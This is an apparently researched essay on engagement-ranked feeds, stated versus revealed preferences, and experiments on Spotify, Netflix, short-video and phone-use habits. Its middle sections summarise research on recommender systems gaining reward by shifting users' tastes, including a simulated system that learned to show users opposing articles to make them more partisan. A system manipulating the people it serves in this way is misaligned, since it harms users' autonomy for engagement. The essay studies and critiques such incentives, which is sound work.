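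Most of the mismatch came from replies. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they objected to, and the algorithm seems to have learned a lot from those replies. The researchers collected the feeds in September and October 2024 without running an experiment, so they can't rule out other explanations. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that reply predictions had been the largest cause of "ragebait". He said X had since multiplied the influence of reply predictions by 15 for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, engagement contained usable information about what people wanted, but X had been giving too much weight to arguments with strangers.

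### How much to trust what people say

Stated preferences also have faults. Survey respondents can ask for more science and less gossip without giving anything up, and doing so makes a good impression on the interviewer. A platform that acted on such answers might produce a feed that few people opened.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem in a study of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first used a mock news feed. They said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considered unreliable. Most of them blamed the ranking for rewarding engagement over quality. The researchers then asked each participant to design a feed for an imaginary person, so that participants would feel less pressure to make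 themselves look good. The resulting feeds had more reliable sources than one built to maximise engagement, and participants considered them more satisfying. In designing the feeds, participants weighed accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance to the imaginary person.

The interviews are more useful for understanding the gap than for measuring it. Kim and colleagues excluded four people whose answers matched their behaviour, because they wanted to talk to people who had experienced a conflict. Designing a feed for somebody else may also encourage idealised answers, since people are often stricter about what someone else consumes than about what they consume themselves.

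The audit of Twitter is less open to this objection. Milli and colleagues asked people about particular tweets they had just read, mixed together so that it wasn't obvious which feed each came from. People have less room to idealise when the question is about a specific tweet. Even so, "do you want to see tweets like this?" is about what the feed should show in general, and people may answer it differently from "did you enjoy this?"

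People may also want what platforms call low quality, as the favourable survey ratings for misinformation suggest. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news across seven social media platforms*, compared how users responded to news on X, Bluesky, LinkedIn, Mastodon and three other networks. Dolan's summary for PsyPost (2025) describes the result as a "seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news". Mastodon's main feed is chronological, so engagement ranking can't be the whole explanation. But the study measured engagement, and people who share an unreliable story may be angry about it or taken in by it. Other readers know that a gossip site is unreliable and read it anyway, without regret, and a platform that hides the site to improve quality overrides their preference.

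People may not have a settled idea of what they want from a feed. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, argue that these preferences emerge through reflection and change with use, so a settings page filled in once will soon be out of date. They tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts with 15 people over ten days. Those whose extension asked brief questions as they scrolled revised their stated preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to initiate changes themselves. If what people watch today differs from what they said they wanted last month, they may simply have changed their minds.

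### A product people would pay to switch off

Putting money at stake gives people a financial reason not to idealise their answers. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with American college students and found that behaviour can misrepresent what people want even when they aren't acting on impulse.

Researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, a common way to estimate what a free product is worth to its users. They then asked how that amount would change if fewer other students used the app. Finally, as Bursztyn explained in Marketplace's *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can't* (2023), they asked students whether they would rather keep things as they were or have the researchers deactivate everyone's accounts, including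 their own, and how much they would pay for that.

Students valued four weeks of TikTok access at $55 on average, or $39 if fewer people on campus were using it, according to the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution. Yet the same students would pay an average of $24 to have it switched off for the whole campus. Including students who didn't use TikTok raised that average to $43, so the non-users must have been willing to pay considerably more. News articles still quote figures from an earlier draft, $59 for access and $28 to switch it off.

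The average student would be $55 worse off quitting TikTok alone but $24 better off if everyone quit, so quitting along with everyone else is worth $79 more to that student than quitting alone. Much of TikTok's apparent value comes from not being left out. Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) call this a product market trap, in which many people feel pressure to use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. They identify fear of missing out as a key reason students use these platforms.

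Remedies for impulsive use wouldn't help much when someone's wish to use an app depends on whether others use it. A student may think carefully before opening TikTok, enjoy it more than the alternative, and not want to stop while her friends are still using it. Her behaviour shows what she wants given what everyone else is doing, but neither it nor a survey asking whether each video was worth her time would show whether she is glad that the app exists.

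College students may be an extreme case, because they live close together and share much of their social life. A four-week shutdown is also different from a world without TikTok. Students could have moved to another app for the month, making the shutdown easier to accept, but the lack of time to build new ways of keeping in touch would make it harder. Students' views also varied around the averages. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a newsletter article about a 2024 version of the paper, puts the share of users who are worse off because of the platform at 60% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram. Many students in the same experiments were glad to have both platforms.

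## How a ranking system can profit from changing preferences

In the models so far, the user's tastes are fixed and the platform tries to learn them. If what people see also changes what they like, a platform can raise engagement by shifting users' tastes toward the items it has, as well as by finding items that suit their existing tastes. Most of what researchers know about shifting tastes comes from theorems and simulations, and the results depend heavily on their assumptions about how tastes change.

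### A taste worth training

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning that trains software to choose the series of actions with the highest total reward. In a feed, each action is a recommendation, and the user is described as a state, which includes everything about them that affects their response to the next item, such as their current tastes. Each recommendation earns a reward, such as a click, and may also move the user into a different state. A myopic system picks the item with the highest immediate reward, while a long-horizon system picks the series with the highest total, usually after multiplying a reward n steps away by γⁿ. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count.

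Suppose a user's expected engagement per showing is 0.6 for cookery videos (A) and 0.5 for celebrity gossip (B). Showing A changes neither value, but each showing of B raises B's value by 0.1, up to a limit of 0.9. Over 20 steps, a myopic system, which maximises immediate engagement, shows A every time and gets a total of 20 × 0.6 = 12. A long-horizon system, which maximises total engagement, shows B every time. It gets 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on the first four steps and 0.9 on each of the remaining 16, for a total of 17.

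| | 20 showings of A | 20 showings of B |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement earned | 12 | 17 |
| Value by the user's original tastes | 12 | 10 |
| Value by the user's final tastes | 12 | 18 |

The company gains 5 by training the user's taste for gossip. She is 2 worse off judged by her original tastes and 6 better off judged by her final ones, and we can't tell from these figures which tastes should count.

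The system doesn't need to look far ahead to choose B. B's running total equals A's after three showings and exceeds it after the fourth. If the series goes on indefinitely, B is the better choice whenever γ is above about 0.52, a level at which the next reward counts for roughly half as much as the present one. Even a myopic system could come to choose B by accident. If it showed B twice as an experiment, B's value would reach 0.7, and B would be the better choice at every step from then on.

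This depends on how fast the taste grows. If each showing raised B's value by only 0.01, B would earn 11.9 over the 20 steps, and a system planning over that period would keep showing A. The incentive matters in practice only if tastes change quickly relative to how far ahead the system plans.

### Better predictions or more predictable users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Individuals' interests may shift, or people the system serves badly may leave, which makes the remaining group more predictable without changing anyone's tastes. In this literature, software has an "incentive" to do something if doing it would raise its score, and the word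 implies no motive.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the training method gives the software no way to learn to act on it. Myopic training, which uses only immediate reward, should hide the incentive to change users, because the reward for changing them comes later. Their experiments show that this can fail. In one, software repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting raises its score by half a point now but lowers it by a whole point on the next turn. Myopically trained software should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

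The researchers then added an outer loop, which ran many copies of the software and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better over time and spread through the population. The software often ended up cooperating, although each copy's training still ignored the future. Even without the outer loop, one simple learning method failed the test in three of five runs, because its current and previous moves tended to match.

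Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Putting a topic in the top position always raised users' interest in it, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interested them. With an outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. This happened only among systems that were more than 60% accurate. They built the drift into the simulation, so their finding is that the outer loop increased it. They tried to prevent this by moving each copy to a different set of users at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. That worked in the simple games but not in the news service.

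A platform's A/B tests resemble an outer loop, because engineers keep whichever ranking formula has the best retention. If one formula happens to make its users' tastes easier to satisfy, it will tend to be kept, even though no one planned this. Krueger and colleagues did not study such tests, and the effect would be weak if tastes changed little during the experiment.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommendation software that plans ahead. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their click logs are identical, but Alice is more likely to read an article about federal politics next. A full description of the problem therefore has to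 include interests that the software never observes. Recommendations can change those interests, which affect later clicks, so a system that maximises long-run clicks can have an incentive to change users' interests.

Under their definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Helpfully, the definition doesn't require anyone to decide what the software intended. But outside a simulation, nobody can observe the hypothetical world.

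In their simulation, a system recommends 30 articles to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The five simulated users range from strongly left to strongly right. The strongly left user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other kinds. Articles from the opposing side make users more partisan, which raises their chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75%.

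The system learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. It first showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of user. In roughly the second quarter of the session, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which few of these users clicked on but which made them more left-wing. It then showed left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and followed the same strategies with users who were not in its training data. It had no way of making the centrist user more partisan, so it showed articles that matched that user's existing tastes.

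Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned nearly as much reward as the tampering strategy, which suggests that a company could avoid deliberate tampering without losing much reward, at least in this small simulation. It is also worrying that repeated training runs produced the tampering strategy even though this alternative existed.

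The strategy increases clicks only because opposing articles make these users more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans based that assumption on research with real social media users, but acknowledge that they simplified it greatly. If opposing articles had no effect, or made people more moderate, showing partisans those articles would only reduce clicks.

One proposed remedy is to reward the system according to a fixed model of what the user liked at the start. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's tastes. But someone who became interested in politics through a new job would keep getting the old feed, because the system couldn't distinguish that change from one it had caused.

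### Drift without planning

Tastes can also become extreme under software that never plans ahead. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in an item as a number that can rise or fall without limit. The paper calls the user's interests degenerate if, given enough time, they move arbitrarily far from where they started, and strongly degenerate if they also never come back.

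In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the logistic function turns the user's interest, u, into the chance of a click. For an item that users warm to, a click raises u by a small fixed amount and a showing without a click lowers it by the same amount. The chance of a click is 73% at u = 1, so interest rises on most showings, and 27% at u = −1, so interest usually falls. A slight liking therefore tends to grow into a strong one, and a slight dislike into aversion. They prove that strong degeneracy follows whenever interest changes in bounded steps and, once it is high or low enough, keeps moving in the same direction by more than some minimum amount on average.

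Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time. Interests drifted fastest under the one that had information on which items would grow on the user most quickly. Next came one that had exact information on the user's current interests, followed by two standard methods that learned from clicks while experimenting. Making a myopic recommender more accurate could therefore speed up the drift. Interests still drifted, though slowly, when recommendations were random, because each item in a fixed stock keeps reappearing. They suggest continually adding new items, so that each needs to appear only a limited number of times. Social media feeds already get new posts constantly, but in this model an "item" can also be a whole category, such as gossip, and new categories are much harder to add.

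Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They represent a user's tastes p and an item q as arrows of length 1, and the user's affinity for the item as p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each showing, the user's tastes move to

p + η(p·q)q,

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how impressionable the user is. People thus move towards what they like and away from what they dislike. If η is 0.1 and a user starts with an affinity of only 0.1 for some item, showing it 20 times raises the affinity to 0.56, and 50 times to 0.996.

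To maximise affinity, the system then only needs to find one item that the user slightly likes and keep showing it. The total loss compared with a perfect match stays bounded however long this continues. High engagement is therefore no evidence that the system models its user's preferences accurately. Dean and Morgenstern instead design a recommender that shows a mixture of items chosen to leave tastes roughly where they began. They prove that this works under certain conditions, including a sufficiently varied stock of content.

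Both models assume that when users see more of what they like, they come to like it even more. Boredom has the opposite effect, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users quickly tire of very similar recommendations. A user who got bored would never reach an affinity of 0.996, because they would enjoy the fiftieth showing less than the fifth.

The models also assume that users consume whatever they are shown. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who notice the feed's influence and consume less. They prove that such users can limit or prevent unwanted shifts in their opinions while still benefiting from the platform. A follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), adds the psychological idea that opinions return to a baseline after a while, so consuming less lets people recover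 their earlier views, though only if they realise that the feed is changing them.

### Estimating and penalising induced shifts

To avoid changing its users' tastes, a company would need to know before launch how a new recommender would affect them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate this from records the company already has.

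The researchers train a neural network on past lists of recommendations and what users chose from them. The network estimates a user's current tastes from their history, and a formula assumed in advance converts those tastes into a probability for each possible choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match users' actual choices. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick a list, use the network to simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat. Averaging many runs shows how tastes would probably change. A related method infers a user's initial tastes from later behaviour, then simulates how they would have developed under a different recommender from the start.

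The next step is to decide which shifts deserve suspicion. Instead of defining bad ones, Carroll and colleagues name some that they consider fairly safe and penalise departures from them. They use two benchmarks:

- The user's initial tastes, which they admit are a crude standard because people change anyway.
- "Natural" shifts, meaning how tastes would have moved without the recommender. Ideally this would describe a user who could see and consider everything available. Carroll and colleagues approximate it with a user who receives random recommendations.

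A recommender's departure from a benchmark is the total engagement of the items the user chose under the tastes the recommender produced, minus what their total would have been under the benchmark tastes. In the example of gossip and cookery, 20 showings of gossip score 17 under the evolving tastes and 10 under the initial ones, a departure of 7. The penalised system maximises a weighted sum of engagement and the value of its choices under each benchmark.

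They tested this on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. Users gradually adopted tastes that they expected their feed to satisfy. The researchers made users choose more consistently in two regions of the circle, so a system could get more engagement by moving users there. With random recommendations, tastes drifted towards the nearer, weaker region. A system trained with reinforcement learning moved almost all users to the farther, stronger one, and a myopic system did the same to a lesser degree.

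The table shows the average totals per user when the systems trained directly on the simulated users.

| System | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by "natural" tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

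The long-horizon system without the penalty earned the most engagement by showing items that had slightly negative value by the users' initial tastes. The penalty corrected this but cut engagement by 30%, to less than the ordinary myopic system earned. Few companies would consider a 30% loss of engagement slight, as Carroll and colleagues do.

In practice a company would have to train and judge its systems with the neural network's estimates. In the simulation these estimates ranked the systems correctly but overrated the unpenalised one, giving it a sum of about 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4. The method also needs an accurate enough formula for how tastes lead to choices. It still worked when the formula was moderately wrong, but some such assumption is unavoidable. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that behaviour alone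 can't reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it.

The random benchmark is the weakest part of the proposal because it detects only changes that a random feed would not have caused. In the gossip example, a random feed would show B about half the time, so the taste for gossip would reach its limit after roughly eight steps. Judged by those "natural" tastes, 20 showings of B are worth about 16. Weighting the three terms equally, as Carroll and colleagues did, gives B 17 + 10 + 16 = 43 and A 36, so the penalised system would still choose B and strengthen the taste for gossip.

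In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that the penalty also applies to changes people welcome. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. This wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences, and a system that kept his tastes stable would thwart it. They propose asking users before showing them things likely to change their tastes, though they concede that a system could get around this by changing the meta-preferences too.

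### How far ahead deployed systems look

Large platforms use reinforcement learning, and Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta that improved results on real services. But planning over the months in which tastes might change is difficult. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain why from inside Pinterest, a site where people collect images. Return visits are infrequent and hard to credit to any particular recommendation. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of data and has to choose among an enormous number of possible actions.

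Pinterest therefore uses rewards that appear by the end of the session. One of them adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation, counting later ones less. Rewards of this kind now help rank its home feed, related images, search results and notifications, and engagement and retention both rose in A/B tests. The taste for gossip in the example takes only four showings to train, so planning over one session would be enough. Such planning would probably miss a taste that took weeks to form.

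The engineers looked further ahead when they chose the rewards. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour that preceded a rise to at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% of these users made that change. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted it, while shallow browsing predicted it poorly once the researchers allowed for how much people had seen. The software plans within a session, but it pursues goals that staff selected because they precede heavier use. Wang and colleagues did not measure tastes, and people may return simply because they found what they already liked.

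*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a longer-term approach by Maystre and colleagues. The approach is based on the hypothesis that recommendations help users by fostering recurring "item-level listening habits". One model predicts whether a user will try an item, and a second predicts how strong the resulting habit would be. The system deliberately favours recommendations that change future behaviour, although its stated aim is the user's long-term satisfaction.

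Researchers have begun to look for changes in taste using simulations without hand-written rules for how users change. *SimUSER* (2025) replaced human users with 50 language-model agents and recommended only action and horror films to them. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, the agents tended to rate those genres higher and very different ones lower. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, so the agents may have reproduced a familiar psychological effect, in which case the experiment doesn't show how strong that effect is in people.

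A field experiment shows how hard the interpretation is. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users gave a ranking boost to videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%, and its engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

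This looks like the gossip example, in which a few showings lead to lasting extra engagement. But Luo and colleagues think the users already liked celebrity videos, and that the software had underestimated this because it had shown them too few until the campaign supplied the missing data. As evidence, they note that the platform continued to recommend more related content after the campaign. The software could have done the same if the campaign had created a new taste, so this evidence doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, the rise did not require a system that planned ahead.

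The users may not have known their own tastes either. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who infer what they like from what they have consumed. Whoever chooses what they see can mislead them about their preferences or help them learn, most effectively by letting them try one thing at a time. If the user in the example had always been capable of enjoying gossip at 0.9 and needed five videos to realise it, her final tastes would be better informed than her original ones, and a penalty based on the original ones would count her discovery as harm.

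## Measured effects on tastes, habits and time spent

Simulated users change their tastes because someone wrote or trained a rule that makes them change. On real platforms, experiments have repeatedly shown that recommendations change what people watch and listen to, but there is much less evidence that they change what people like. Platforms record only behaviour, so the best sign of a changed taste is a change in behaviour that lasts after the recommendations return to normal. Few experiments have run long enough to look for such lasting changes.

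### Podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, analysed two weeks of data from an experiment on Spotify in the spring of 2019. The subjects were 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries, none of whom had ever played or followed a podcast on the service. The app's home page showed each of them a shelf of ten podcasts. For just under half of them, a neural network chose the ten using the person's music history and demographic details. The rest saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own gender, age group and country.

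Personalisation raised the number of podcasts played per user by 28.9%, from a low base of 0.077. About 6.5% of the personalised group tried a podcast, compared with 4.8% of the comparison group. These extra listeners account for the whole gain, since people who would have tried a podcast anyway played slightly fewer.

To measure the diversity of each person's listening, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

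−Σ s ln(s),

where s is the share of a person's listening that falls into each of 13 categories. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their time equally between comedy and sport scores 0.69. Among people who played anything, the average was 0.62 in the comparison group and 11.5% lower in the personalised group. Listeners also became less like one another, by about 6% on a separate measure. Personalisation therefore seems to have narrowed what each person heard while spreading the group as a whole more widely.

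The narrowing may be partly an effect of labelling. Listeners in the comparison group played only about 1.6 podcasts each, and a single podcast can carry several category labels. If the neural network favoured podcasts with fewer labels, entropy would fall even if people's listening was just as varied. Holtz and colleagues couldn't rule this out.

The personalised group also played 10.5% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations might be affecting people's preferences, but some users may have searched for a show they had noticed on the shelf.

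When the experiment ended, the differences between the groups in the amount and diversity of listening shrank quickly, and some disappeared. This is evidence against a durable change in taste, because a new interest in true crime, for example, should persist after the recommendations that introduced it stop. It also suggests that two weeks of recommendations did not create a lasting habit of listening to podcasts.

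However, the experiment is a weak test of what a feed can do over several years. The ten suggestions never changed, and the shelf disappeared as soon as a user played or followed any podcast, so the people who responded to it stopped seeing it. In late May Spotify also gave everyone the personalised shelf, in a less prominent position. This would have tended to shrink any difference between the groups, whether or not tastes had changed, so the first few weeks after the experiment are the most informative.

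### How far Netflix steers viewing

Spotify's users were new to podcasts, whereas Netflix has long recommended films and series to its subscribers. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much those recommendations influence viewing, using 35 days of data from early 2025 on about 2 million American subscribers. Netflix employed or paid all the researchers.

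Their model uses each user's past viewing to estimate how much that user would value each title, and adds a bonus if Netflix recommends it. Separating out the bonus let them calculate how viewing would change if Netflix chose its recommendations differently. The table compares three alternatives with the current system. Engagement is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, and concentration is the sum of the titles' squared shares of viewing, which rises when a few titles dominate.

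| Alternative recommendations | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| An older personalised method | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles, for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Titles picked at random | −16% | −2.5% |

Even if Netflix recommended titles at random, engagement would be 84% of what it is now. People could still search for titles and continue series they had already started.

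People to whom Netflix recommends a title are far more likely to watch it than the average person to whom it doesn't. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that just over half of this gap (51.3%) exists because Netflix picks people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8% is the effect a recommendation would have on an average user, and the remaining 41.9% arises because Netflix picks people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect. Simply comparing how often the two groups watch the title would therefore make the effect of recommendations look about twice as large as it is.

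The researchers checked the model against a five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users, in which some kinds of title appeared more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they watched. This is good evidence that the model handles small changes to the recommendations, but its estimates for replacing the whole system, a much larger change, depend more heavily on its assumptions. The model also lets a user's preferences change with their viewing history, but it isn't designed to show whether watching a crime drama gave someone a taste for crime dramas or revealed one they already had.

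A later Netflix experiment avoids much of this modelling. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement engineers made during the period. The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. Viewing moved from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, and hardly at all towards obscure ones.

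People given the improved recommendations finished or watched much of about 1.3% more titles, but the titles they played were, on average, no better matched to them. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations persuaded people to try additional titles that suited them less well, which offset better matches elsewhere. The gains held steady or grew over the 60 days. The researchers didn't test whether the gains would last after a return to the old recommender, so the experiment shows that better matching increases viewing but not whether it changes taste.

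The seemingly conflicting Spotify and Netflix results on whether personalisation narrows what an individual consumes can both be true, because the Netflix researchers counted titles and the Spotify researchers counted categories. A person who watches five crime dramas instead of four has added a title without adding a category.

### A reminder to go to bed

An experiment in which celebrities told late-night viewers to go to bed had effects that lasted for weeks. It ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, and Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 from the untreated group. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded the reminders, most of which were under thirty seconds long. Once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed, the platform stopped boosting the reminders for that user.

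The boost could therefore change only one video for each user, on a platform that shows the average user about 400 a day. During the week, 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the untreated group. Yet late-night use rose by 14.75% across the whole treated group, and total use by 2.18%. If the boost affected only people who received a reminder solely because of the boost, their late-night use must have risen by about 93% and their total use by 13.5%.

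Total use remained 0.8–1.0% higher in the treated group for the next six weeks, after which Luo and colleagues could no longer detect a difference. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

One short clip seems unlikely to have done all this by itself. Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign led the software to detect a latent demand for celebrity videos, a taste that users already had but that their records didn't show.

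To test this account, the researchers split the number of videos that people played in each category into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × conversion rate,

where the conversion rate is the share of recommended videos that the user plays. Recommendations rose most in categories that already featured heavily in the feeds of celebrity fans, such as games and anime. Conversion rates rose in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity culture, Luo and colleagues argue, conversion rates should have risen most in the categories closest to it. They attribute the general rise to software that had become better at choosing videos within each category. Time spent on live streams, which the ranking change did not affect, stayed the same, so users probably hadn't just grown fonder of the platform.

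Some of the evidence fits this account less well. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to celebrity videos rose by 0.58% in relative terms, from 2.03% to about 2.04%, while the share for games rose by 3.89%. If the recommender had detected a hidden demand for celebrities, one would expect celebrity videos to gain the most. Luo and colleagues predicted that the recommender would learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates roughly followed that pattern, but the differences between user groups were not statistically significant.

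Habit is another possible explanation, since a week of later nights may have accustomed some people to watching late at night. Luo and colleagues argue that a habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of videos changed. But a late-night habit could also change the mix, because people may watch different things at 2 a.m. than at lunchtime. The late-night effect also outlasted the effect on total use, which is consistent with habit.

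### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) study how much a few weeks of changed use can affect later use. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today increases demand for it tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. A keen pianist, for example, may have a habit of playing but no self-control problem.

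Their experiment began in the spring of 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who owned Android phones. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over 15 weeks. The researchers randomised two treatments independently to measure one part of addiction with each.

- **A temporary payment, to detect habit.** A quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use during one three-week period. They used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, a fall of 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped they still used them for 19 minutes a day less, and in the three weeks after that for 12 minutes less.
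- **Optional time limits, to detect self-control problems.** About 60% of participants could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks, although someone who always used the apps exactly as planned would have no reason to pay for a restriction.

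To combine the two results, Allcott and colleagues treat habit as a stock, s, that grows with use, x:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ),

where each period t lasts three weeks and ρ sets how much of the habit carries over. A larger stock makes using the apps more attractive. Temptation adds a further pull, which people feel when they pick up the phone but don't count when they plan ahead. Without temptation, use would fall immediately, which would weaken the habit and reduce use further.

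The averages above are enough for a rough calculation. If use responds in proportion to the stock of habit, falls of 56, 19 and 12 minutes imply that ρ is about 0.29 and a lasting change in temptation eventually has about 1.9 times its immediate effect. The 22 minutes that people cut with the limits would then grow to about 42. The full model, which also allows for some planning ahead, gives 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use of these apps.

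The 31% is therefore estimated from a model rather than observed directly in the experiment. It assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, so the true figure would be higher if they removed only some. But the surveys guided people through setting their limits, and the researchers expect that offering the feature alone would have reduced use by less.

Participants understood that their use was habit-forming, and predicted fairly accurately that the payment would continue to affect it after the payment ended. But those who knew that payments were coming barely cut down beforehand, although doing so would have made the later reduction easier. Participants also underestimated their future use by about 4%.

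The experiment changed payments and limits, but not the feed, so it can't show how much of the 31% is due to engagement ranking. The total also includes time spent in web browsers. Ranking may also have contributed to the persistence that looks like habit, because someone who uses an app less gives it less new data, which could make its recommendations less appealing.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, emphasizes how much people differ. In its model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief adds that habit is not necessarily harmful in itself, since it can reflect learning or an investment that pays off. Paying participants to reduce their use improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, about as much as a four-week break from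 Facebook did in an earlier study. Participants mainly reported better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

The brief still relies on data from 2020, when short videos were much less common. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment since, but there is newer evidence on parts of it. FORRT's *Reducing problematic social media use via a package intervention*, an entry in a register of replications, records that in 2026 Olgun and colleagues successfully repeated a study by Stinson and Dallery. They used contingency management, which rewards people for meeting targets. This supports the idea that incentives can reduce social media use, but it doesn't test the 31% figure.

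Other researchers doubt that "addiction" is the right word. Gunschera (2026) measured how much effort people would make for a reward in two experiments with 95 and 235 participants. Participants did not want TikTok more than Netflix, and those who reported being addicted to TikTok did not want it more than others did. In Nautilus' *Social Media Is Not Heroin*, the researcher Wadsley says that most people in his study could cut their social media use substantially without severe effects on mood or cravings, and that heavy use may be better described as a habit. The students in his study spent more time on video games and online shopping, so their total screen time fell much less than their social media use. The 2020 experiment could have missed some such substitution, because it measured time on phones but not on televisions or laptops.

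### Telling a taste from a habit or a discovery

The same viewing record could result from a changed taste, a new habit, or an existing taste that the software has only just detected. Suppose a platform shows a woman extra celebrity gossip for a month, and she watches more gossip for months afterwards. She may have come to like it more, or she may have got used to opening the app at bedtime, when it usually plays gossip. She may also have liked gossip all along, before the software detected it.

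An experiment that randomises twice could show whether extra gossip viewing comes only from better recommendations or also from a change in the users themselves. First, the platform would show extra gossip to a random half of the participants for a month. It would then randomly assign all participants to either a ranking that uses data from that month or a copy saved before the month began, which would ignore all later behaviour. If the extra viewing came only from better recommendations, it would stop under the old copy, so if it continued, something about the users themselves must have changed.

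The researchers would also need to separate taste from habit. They could ask all participants to choose from the same menu of videos, outside the app and at an unusual time of day. People who had come to like gossip should choose more of it, while people with only a bedtime habit should not.

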